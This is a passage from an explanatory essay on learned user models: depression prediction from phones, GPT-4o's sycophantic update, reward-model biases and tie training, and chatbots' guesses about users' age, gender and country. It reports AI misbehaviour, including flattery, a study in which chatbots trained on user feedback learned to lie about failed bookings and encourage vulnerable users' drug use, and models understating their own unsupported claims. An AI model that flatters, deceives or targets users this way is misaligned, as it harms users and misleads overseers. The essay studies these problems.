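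One of the older methods reached 69% balanced accuracy when Xu and colleagues trained it on the first 80% of every student's data and tested it on the rest, but 50% when they tested it on a held-out year. Each record covered four weeks and students answered surveys weekly, so the first test records probably also shared many days with the last training records. The method got about 49% on returning students in a different year, so new people were not the only difficulty.

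Splitting each person's data by time is legitimate for an app that will first collect several weeks of survey answers from every user. Presenting the result as accuracy for new users is a mistake.

### What a transfer test reveals about causes

Failing a transfer test doesn't show that a marker has no causal connection with depression. Suppose depression makes half of the people who have it stay at home, at a university and in the country as a whole. Other reasons keep 10% of students at home, but 40% of the general population. If 200 of every 1,000 people in each group are depressed, and the reasons are independent, the results are:

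| Group | Depressed and at home | Not depressed and at home | Share of those at home who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 110 | 80 | 58% |
| General population | 140 | 320 | 30% |

Depression has the same effect in both groups, but staying at home is a much better sign of depression among students. A model trained on students would therefore raise far too many false alarms elsewhere, even though staying at home is a real consequence of depression.

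Passing a test in a new place is also limited evidence about causes, because a confounder may operate the same way in both places. Passing a very wide range of tests would be stronger evidence. Suppose a lockdown keeps all 1,000 students at home. If the original link arose because depression keeps people at home, 20% of them will still be depressed. If it arose because staying at home makes people depressed, the figure should rise to 58%. The earlier data fit both explanations equally well, but the best guess about a student is "not depressed" under the first and "depressed" under the second. A model that is reliably right after changes like this must contain information about which way the effect runs.

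Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general version of this. They consider a system that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a payoff U. Its regret δ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | system's policy]

The environment then changes through local interventions, which alter one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. According to the theorem, if regret stays low under all such interventions and mixtures of them, the system's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff, and the model becomes exact as δ falls to zero. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches and using them to calculate the probabilities and the direction of each causal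 link.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep judging risk well without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this.

The theorem applies only to systems that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, whereas the phone studies covered only two universities and a few years. It is also limited to decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to diagnosing depression but not to treating it, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different kinds of generalisation may require different amounts of causal knowledge. If so, a model might work on a new campus with little causal knowledge.

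### Why using only causes did not help

If broad adaptation requires causal knowledge, training models only on the causes of an outcome might help them adapt. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by comparing models trained on causal features with models trained on all available features. They used 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For diabetes, the causal features included education and past smoking, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause, or obesity, where the influence may run both ways.

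The models that used all the features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original group and in new ones, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the models that used only causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Five tasks included features that were probably consequences of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new groups in all five. Models that used only these consequences did very badly in new groups in two of the five tasks. This may be relevant to phone sensing, where many of the features, such as moving less, are plausible consequences of depression.

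The two papers are compatible because knowing the causal structure doesn't require using only causes as inputs. The doctor on the new ward still looks at symptoms, which are consequences of disease, because ignoring them would make the diagnosis worse. The doctor uses causal knowledge to decide how much weight to give each symptom there.

The changes also differed in size. The usual argument for causal features concerns the worst case:

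θ(causal) = the θ that minimises the largest possible value of E[loss(Y, f(X; θ))]

Here f(X; θ) is the prediction that a model with parameters θ makes from features X, and the largest value is taken over arbitrarily large interventions on those features. The argument assumes that the data include all direct causes of Y and that the way they produce Y never changes. Under milder changes, a model that also uses other information can do better. Nastl and Hardt's simulations confirmed this, with causal features doing better only after a strong shift. The strength of a real cause can also vary. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes may improve results in Tennessee but seem to do much less in California.

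*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several features labelled causal related differently to the outcome in different groups, while some non-causal features stayed stable. On this view, the study shows that the theory's assumptions failed but doesn't test the theory itself. The objection is fair, but Nastl and Hardt draw nearly the same conclusion. Developers still can't simply assume that causal features will be stable.

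Some evidence from medicine points the other way. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) reports that choosing predictors by their causal links can help clinical models work in new settings, partly by making them simpler. One approach it describes keeps both causes and consequences as predictors, so it doesn't conflict with the doctor's use of symptoms.

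### Screening with a marker that is not a cause

A clinic needs only a prediction to decide whom to assess. A clinician can then ask whether the person has been at home because of low mood, a new baby or a broken leg.

The marker still has to be accurate enough to make the assessments worthwhile. The classifier in the 2015 study identified 88% of people with symptoms and correctly cleared 85% of the others. With the same accuracy among 1,000 people, 200 of them depressed, it would flag about 298, of whom 59% would be depressed. Reorder's balanced accuracy on new datasets was about 55%. A screen that identified 55% of the depressed people and cleared 55% of the others would flag 470 people and miss 90 of the 200 who were depressed. Only 23% of those flagged would be depressed, compared with 20% of people chosen at random.

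Müller and colleagues warn that a missed case may discourage someone from seeking help, while false alarms take up scarce appointments. A clinic could reduce the danger from missed cases by never telling people that the lack of an alert means they are well. It should also check the marker against clinicians' diagnoses in its own patients. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of research on undergraduates, found that few studies had used such diagnoses and rated the quality of evidence as very low in all of them.

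Using the same marker to choose a treatment would require causal evidence. Saeb and colleagues imagined apps that detect withdrawal and encourage activities likely to improve mood. Going out more may well help some people, but a prompt to leave the house is little use to someone who is at home with flu. A randomised experiment could show whether such prompts improve mood overall.

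## Training a chatbot on thumbs-up: GPT-4o in April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up seems a much clearer sign of approval than behavior a phone can record, such as a pause on a post. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Within days the company withdrew the new version because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

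### How ratings become a reward model

Nobody can rate every answer that a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Typically, each training example is a question with two answers, one of which a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

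P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The chatbot then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

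A reward model is therefore a user model, usually of an average rater, and it shapes how the chatbot treats everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one that predicts whether users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. People who gave more of them also tended to keep using the service. But the paper warns that the score mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

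### What else earns approval

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a café can tell at once whether the answer is warm, thorough and confident. It may take them a year to find out whether the advice was good, long after they have given it a thumbs-up.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that can affect ratings without making an answer better: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In a sample of the training data for several widely used reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The association could be spurious, since careful writers may use more lists and also make fewer mistakes.

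The researchers isolated each feature by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of the judges in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had turned weak patterns in the ratings into much stronger preferences.

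Collecting more ratings of the same kind may not help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed a related method that trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers. Take one feature that matters, quality, and one that doesn't, length. Let μ_q and μ_l be the average differences in quality and length between preferred and rejected answers, and let ρ measure how closely the two differences go together. With both differences scaled to have a mean square of 1, and as long as training changes the model only slightly, the weight it puts on length is proportional to:

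(μ_l − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

This is zero only if preferred answers are longer by exactly as much as their better quality would predict. The number of ratings doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the same unwanted weight. In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy stayed at around 25% when the irrelevant features pointed the wrong way, whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

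### The update and its withdrawal

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed account of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI already trained its models on a weighted combination of signals, such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to another. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

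The accounts don't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the primary one, the frank answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. This could happen even if both signals predicted exactly what they were built to predict.

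Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

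The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

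The live comparison probably showed correctly whether people liked the new version. Its weakness, as with Twitter's tests of its feed, was the outcome measured. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in these comparisons, but it had also trained the model partly to increase them, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had become more useful.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

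Neither account includes an estimate of how much each change contributed. In the second, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part", that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. To separate the causes, OpenAI could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure sycophancy in each version. The shares still might not add up to 100%, because a change that is harmless alone can matter in combination with others. The thumbs signal is a plausible main cause, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

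### An earlier warning from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had already shown that training on user feedback could lead to worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers repeatedly trained small chatbots on ratings from users played by other language models, in conversations about personal problems, ticket bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. The chatbots mostly behaved well at first, but within a few rounds they encouraged users' drug habits and claimed that failed bookings had gone through, because the simulated users rewarded this.

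In one version of the experiment, as few as 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the rest sensible advice. In effect, it had learned a second user model, which predicted what each user would approve of. Average ratings would be a poor way to detect this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little or no change.

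The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real feedback would have this effect. But it does show that targeting can develop without the developer intending it.

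### Approval now and benefit later

*RLHS* (2025) compared real people's immediate and later approval of two chatbots in an online marketplace task. One was trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. At first, people were marginally more satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, rating it 3.74 on average. Once they learned the outcomes, its average fell to 2.65, compared with 3.71 for the other chatbot. The second chatbot also did better on an objective measure of how well users' choices had served them. This is direct evidence that immediate ratings can favour the less useful assistant, though it comes from one kind of task and a small model.

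Evidence from real conversations is broader but less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential", the potential to leave people less in control of their own beliefs, values or actions. For every type it examined, exchanges with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average exchange.

People choose whether to rate an answer, and those in the flagged conversations may have liked the chatbot more to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that they approved because of the troubling content. The ratings also don't measure what happened to anyone afterwards. But a developer who trained on them would still reward these exchanges more than average.

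### Teaching a model to ignore a feature

Causal reward modelling tries to make an answer's score depend only on what makes the answer better. One method, tie training, adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in something that shouldn't matter. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, used it to stop a language model from favouring answers with emojis:

1. Take a preferred answer from the existing data.
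2. Make a copy with every emoji removed and nothing else changed.
3. Pick one of the two versions at random and label it the winner.
4. Add many such pairs to the ordinary comparisons, and train on everything in the usual way.

If m is the difference between the scores of the two versions, the average penalty for a tied pair is:

loss(m) = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

Suppose emojis raise a score by two points. The penalty is 0.13 when the random label favours the version with emojis and 2.13 when it favours the plain version, so the average is 1.13. If the scores were equal, the penalty would always be 0.69. Training therefore pushes m, the difference between the scores, towards zero. Because the versions differ only in their emojis, it does this by reducing the effect of emojis on the score. The model still learns from the ordinary comparisons what makes an answer better.

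A post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, reports an experiment in which a small language model recommended hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as street numbers almost perfectly predicted which hotel was better. When the researchers reversed that correlation, the model chose the better hotel 64% of the time after ordinary training and 87% after tie training. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%.

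The choice of ties matters too, because the model learns nothing from a pair it already scores equally. In the emoji task, the safer answer was always the right choice, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The model reached 59.3% accuracy with 500 randomly chosen ties and 68.4% when the researchers picked the pairs that an earlier version had scored most unequally. These are artificial tasks with a known irrelevant feature, and the researchers say building reliable ties for natural data remains an open problem.

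Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a related correction on the reward models they had tested. Their new pairs set a preferred answer against a rejected answer rewritten to exaggerate one of the five features, which taught the models to penalise the feature and not just ignore it. Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But the results varied by feature:

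| Exaggerated feature | Change in disagreement with human judges (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The researchers attribute the last two results to overcorrection. The reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, so penalising sycophancy moved them further from the human judgements. That may not be a bad thing, because the judges also gave their opinion straight after reading, and agreeing with them more closely on flattery would not necessarily make a chatbot more helpful.

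### The features someone has to list

If people gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up because it flattered them, flattery was a cause of their approval, and even a perfect causal model of approval would reward it. Flattery is irrelevant to whether the answer helped, but a developer has to base that judgement on something other than the ratings. Developers also have to list features such as emojis and flattery before they can make pairs of answers that isolate them.

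Other methods also depend on such lists. *BiasReducer* (2026) looks for patterns inside a reward model that correspond to particular features, but developers first choose the features, such as length, sycophancy and confidence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a model to separate relevant from irrelevant information, then tests it on two named features, length and sycophancy.

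Correcting a listed feature can also make an unlisted one worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared in the same training without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. They recommend checking a chatbot's answers after it has trained on the corrected reward, and measuring accuracy and several other features as well as the corrected one.

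Developers can list the qualities that should matter instead of every possible distraction, and that list is probably shorter and easier to write. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to name the qualities of a good answer, such as accuracy and relevance, and to write better and worse versions of answers on each. They also paired answers with unrelated questions and labelled them as ties, since neither answer was useful. With one base model, their method averaged 87.8% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method of making reward models more robust. Some other versions did worse than the earlier method on chat questions, by up to about three points on the harder ones.

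The post on tie training argues that ties can reduce the influence of features nobody has named, as long as the paired answers are equally good and differ in many ways. Nobody would need to list the features, but someone would still have to judge whether two answers are equally good. In a reply to the post, one of the researchers accepts that if the best available judgement is only a careful impression of quality, tie training can't take a model beyond it.

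## What chat assistants guess about their users

A reward model usually predicts the approval of an average rater. Chat assistants also make guesses about the particular user, such as their age, where they live or what they would like for their birthday. Some guesses draw on months of conversation and others on a few remarks. Whether these guesses are right is a separate question from whether they change a chatbot's advice.

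### Guesses from donated chat histories

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a language model could work out about people from their past conversations. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They already knew each person's age bracket, gender and country.

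The study used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to remove messages in which users described themselves. The filter would drop "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" but keep "How do I pay my loan?" The same model then guessed the three attributes from the remaining messages, giving two or three sentences of reasons each time. It started with the first 5% of each history and guessed again after every further 5%. Because one model did both jobs, it never based a guess on a message it had recognised as a self-description. Indirect clues remained, including local slang, currencies and the language the user wrote in.

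The researchers scored the guesses with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, recall is the share of women the model identified as women, and precision is the share of its "female" guesses that were right. The overall score, an average across groups weighted by their size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional classifier trained on vocabulary, style and topics scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was much better on country but only slightly better on age.

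The results for each group were far less even:

| Group | People | Correctly identified | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% | 0.84 |
| Women | 360 | 50% | 0.61 |
| India | 456 | 95% | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% | 0.89 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% | 0.69 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% | 0.64 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% | 0.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% | 0.00 |

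The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It misidentified about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians, and it did not identify anyone aged 45 or over.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Questions about coding, Linux or finance suggest a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggests someone in the United States or Britain.
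- Fluent English without local slang or currency suggests an American.
- An interest in current software and trends suggests someone young.

A model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer, but here the errors matched the stereotypes. Of the 124 guesses that named a country outside the four, 113 named the United States or Britain. Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which kept them from being mistaken for Americans.

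The paper's discussion says that the model took half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons, but the paper's figures don't support this. The model guessed the wrong country for 200 people, and only 113 of those guesses were "United States" or "United Kingdom". Its precision for India (0.88) implies that it also placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India. The abstract more safely says that the model "often" misread these users as American or British.

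Longer histories didn't correct the errors. The model identified 46% of women from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from all their messages. For people aged 45 or over, accuracy was zero at both points. For Brazilians, it fell from 94% to 81%.

The study covered one compressed open model and a group of crowdworkers who were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. Other models may make different mistakes. The study also measured only the guesses, although the researchers worry about what advertisers could do with them.

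### How good averages hide systematic errors

The overall score gives each group a weight equal to its share of the people:

weighted F1 = Σ (n_g / N) × F1_g

Here n_g is the number of people in group g and N is the total. The 59 people aged 45 or over make up 5.6% of the sample. Identifying them perfectly would have raised the age score only from 0.51 to about 0.56, if the other groups' scores had stayed the same. Weighting each age group equally lowers the score to 0.38.

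A subset of 212 Indian participants shows the same effect for gender. The model scored 0.88 on their ChatGPT histories. This was higher than 0.76 largely because 82% of the subset were men, and the model still identified only 53% of the women.

A stereotype can also be the best available guess. Suppose a service has 660 male and 340 female users, and that 600 of the men and 170 of the women ask technical questions. A rule that calls every technical user a man and everyone else a woman is right about 770 of the 1,000 users. Since 78% of technical users are men, "man" is the more likely answer for each of them. But the rule is wrong about every technical woman, no matter how many more coding questions she asks. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real results for gender.

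In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in guesses about people's values. They gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, and compared the models' answers to 55 questions with each person's own. The profiles improved the match for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the middle of their demographic group than their own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer to the middle than that person about 50% of the time.

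Some of this guessing is reasonable, because the middle of a group is the safest guess about a stranger. But a system goes wrong when it treats that guess as knowledge of the individual. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated conversation, the 81% figure fell to 32%, but the correlation also fell, to 0.54 or 0.57 depending on the topic.

### Models that decline to guess

Zaman and Garimella's instructions required an answer, and for gender they allowed only "male" or "female". A model might have misclassified fewer women if "I can't tell" had been an option.

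Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, counted how often models take that option. They asked 18 models to infer the gender, race, wealth, location and education of the person who wrote each of 212 neutral questions. For a question about what to know before going on a cruise, one set of answers described a white, well-off, educated woman from a city, reasoning that women plan ahead and cruises cost money. Across all the questions, most models guessed "male" far more often than "female" and almost never guessed "Black" or "rural".

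When researchers asked for guesses about users, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Instructions that encouraged models to abstain also reduced guessing substantially. The results show that developers have a good deal of control over how often models guess, though they don't show how often models do so unprompted.

### Filling in a life from three facts

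An assistant often knows much less about a user than a full chat history would reveal. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) studies how models behave in that situation using MirageBench, a test that measures over-inference, or making claims about a user that the user's own words don't support.

The researchers wrote or collected profiles of 150 imaginary people, each with 15 attributes, and showed twelve models only three facts about each person. One person was a software engineer at a Seattle start-up who had been rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat had knocked over the morning coffee. A third of the people fitted common stereotypes, a third defied them and the rest did neither. The models then performed six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday present.

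Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four categories:

- **Grounded:** the claim restates something the user said.
- **Reasonable:** it takes one common-sense step beyond the facts.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on what people of that kind are supposed to be like, such as the idea that an engineer's flat is modern and functional.
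- **Fabricated:** nothing in the facts supports it.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two categories. It averaged 42% and ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping. Only 24% to 31% of the claims restated what the user had said.

These figures include any claim the assistant had no basis for, whether or not it was false. Some of the engineers may well have modern flats, for example, but the judge counted a claim as unsupported even if it matched the hidden profile, because a real assistant would have had no way to know.

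The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's flat | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 27.0% |

The 42% partly reflects what the researchers asked for. A model can't describe a flat it knows nothing about without making something up, and a user who asks a chatbot what it thinks their home looks like probably won't mistake the guess for knowledge. A convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements, and the three facts rarely include any. The standing instructions also told every model to be "specific and personalized". Leaving out the flat and the letter lowers the overall rate to about 34%. Even for the birthday present, where a model could have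 used the stated hobbies, more than a quarter of the claims had no support.

Using a model as the judge is another weakness. The researchers had one person label 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's decisions. The person and the judge agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported. The person rejected 14 claims that the judge had accepted and accepted 6 that it had rejected, which suggests that the judge didn't inflate the rates. But the check used only one annotator, and no second model repeated the judging. The judge also came from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate, so small differences between models should be treated with some caution.

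### Asking the model to check itself

One possible safeguard is to have a model review its own claims before anyone stores or uses them. Sun and colleagues asked each model to sort the claims in its own answers into the same four categories.

Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its own claims unsupported, the lowest share of the twelve models, but the judge labelled 49% of them unsupported, its highest figure for any model. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58% of its claims unsupported, the highest share, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60. With so few models the estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06), so there may be no real relationship. These results still give no reason to think that a model that reports few unsupported claims makes few of them.

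Differences in strictness could explain this. A lenient model calls nearly all its guesses reasonable, and a strict one flags many that the judge would accept. The models and the judge also extracted claims separately, and GPT-5.5 listed almost three times as many per answer as the judge did.

Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. For nine of the twelve models, the self-check identified answers with more unsupported claims than usual for that model with an AUC of at least 0.74. A company could therefore use a self-check to decide which answers to examine first, but not to choose between models.

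### Guesses that stay in memory

A bad guess in a dating profile does little harm if the user deletes it. It matters more if the assistant saves it, because it may treat the guess as a fact in later conversations.

Sun and colleagues ran a small trial in which each model kept a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth, and it dropped only 0.4% of them from one round to the next. Nine of the twelve models added guesses at a nearly constant rate. GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15 attributes but replaced most of them each round.

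The trial used only two imaginary people, and its instructions barred models from removing an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. Some build-up was therefore inevitable, and the totals are weak evidence about commercial products. The lack of corrections is more informative, since the instructions allowed them. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew a guess because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5, for example, recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

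The researchers recommend labelling each entry in an assistant's memory as stated by the user, inferred from a particular statement, or unsupported by evidence. The assistant could then ask the user about the unsupported entries. They did not test whether this would help.

### True preferences used at the wrong time

A memory that contains only facts can still mislead an assistant. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong beat asks for music to help them sleep. The stored preference is correct, but an assistant that applies it will recommend music that keeps them awake.

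*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called RPEval to measure this problem. Each item pairs an everyday request with a stored preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, include it among other suggestions or base the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, although the researchers had told them to consider whether each preference applied.

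The task was even harder when there were several irrelevant preferences at once. People rejected all of them in 75% of cases, the best model did so in 12%, and GPT-5 never did. When the models wrote full answers, they rarely overlooked a useful preference. Far more often, they narrowed the answer to fit an irrelevant one or added suggestions the user didn't need.

Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are too few to establish this, and the smallest had the lowest score when it had only one preference to ignore. The requests and preferences were also artificial, and people can reasonably disagree about when a preference applies. Still, the gap between 86% and 38% is large.

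Their proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from the wording of the request:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The last term is how plausible an intention is, given the user's known preferences. The term before it is how likely a user with that intention would be to phrase the request this way. Few people want drums at bedtime, so someone who did would probably mention it. A plain request for sleep music therefore suggests that the user wants ordinary sleep music. The system uses a language model to rank the possible intentions on each term and picks the one with the best combined rank.

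In one comparison using several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best alternative. It still misused at least one preference in about three-quarters of cases. It also fixed about 80% of the failures that the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant.

### ChatGPT's estimate of age

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began using guesses about ChatGPT users' ages to decide which version of the product they get. The rollout was to reach the European Union some weeks later. The company had written in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict.

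OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of signal: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. The age estimate can change over time and can override a stated date of birth. If the estimate is uncertain or the system lacks information, it applies the protections for under-18s.

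Those protections reduce exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. In August 2026 OpenAI bundled them into ChatGPT for Teens and added more. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. Anyone the system estimates to be under 18 gets it by default, so mistaking an adult for a minor now changes more of the product than it did in January.

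Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. According to the help page, Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

None of the signals measures age directly. Teenagers tend to use ChatGPT at different times from adults, and to ask about different things, because of school and bedtimes. An adult who works nights or teaches maths to 14-year-olds may look much like a teenager in the records.

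### Errors in both directions

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect", but neither that page nor the January announcement gives an error rate. The best available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder and Sherwood News, which both covered the report, the system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder also puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults. Neither outlet explains how OpenAI measured the rate, and the system may have improved since.

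*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a later test, by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which ChatGPT also missed users who appeared to be teenagers. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 messages from adult accounts, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot replied with remarks about being 13, but the accounts still didn't change.

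Two parts of one product can treat the same user as different ages. In this test, the language model used the stated age in its replies, but the system that assigns the teen version did not act on it. However, the testers were only posing as teenagers, and their other signals may have looked adult, so the test can't show how many real teenagers the system misses.

Adults have complained about the opposite mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some were put in the teen version after the January rollout. The Italian edition, TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca*, mentions that people with new accounts and people who are active late at night risk being misclassified, even if they pay for the service. Some adults objected to providing identity documents to correct ChatGPT's mistake. Neither article gives a count.

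### Why half of the flagged accounts could belong to adults

The missing figure is the share of adults whom the system wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many mistakes, because most users are adults.

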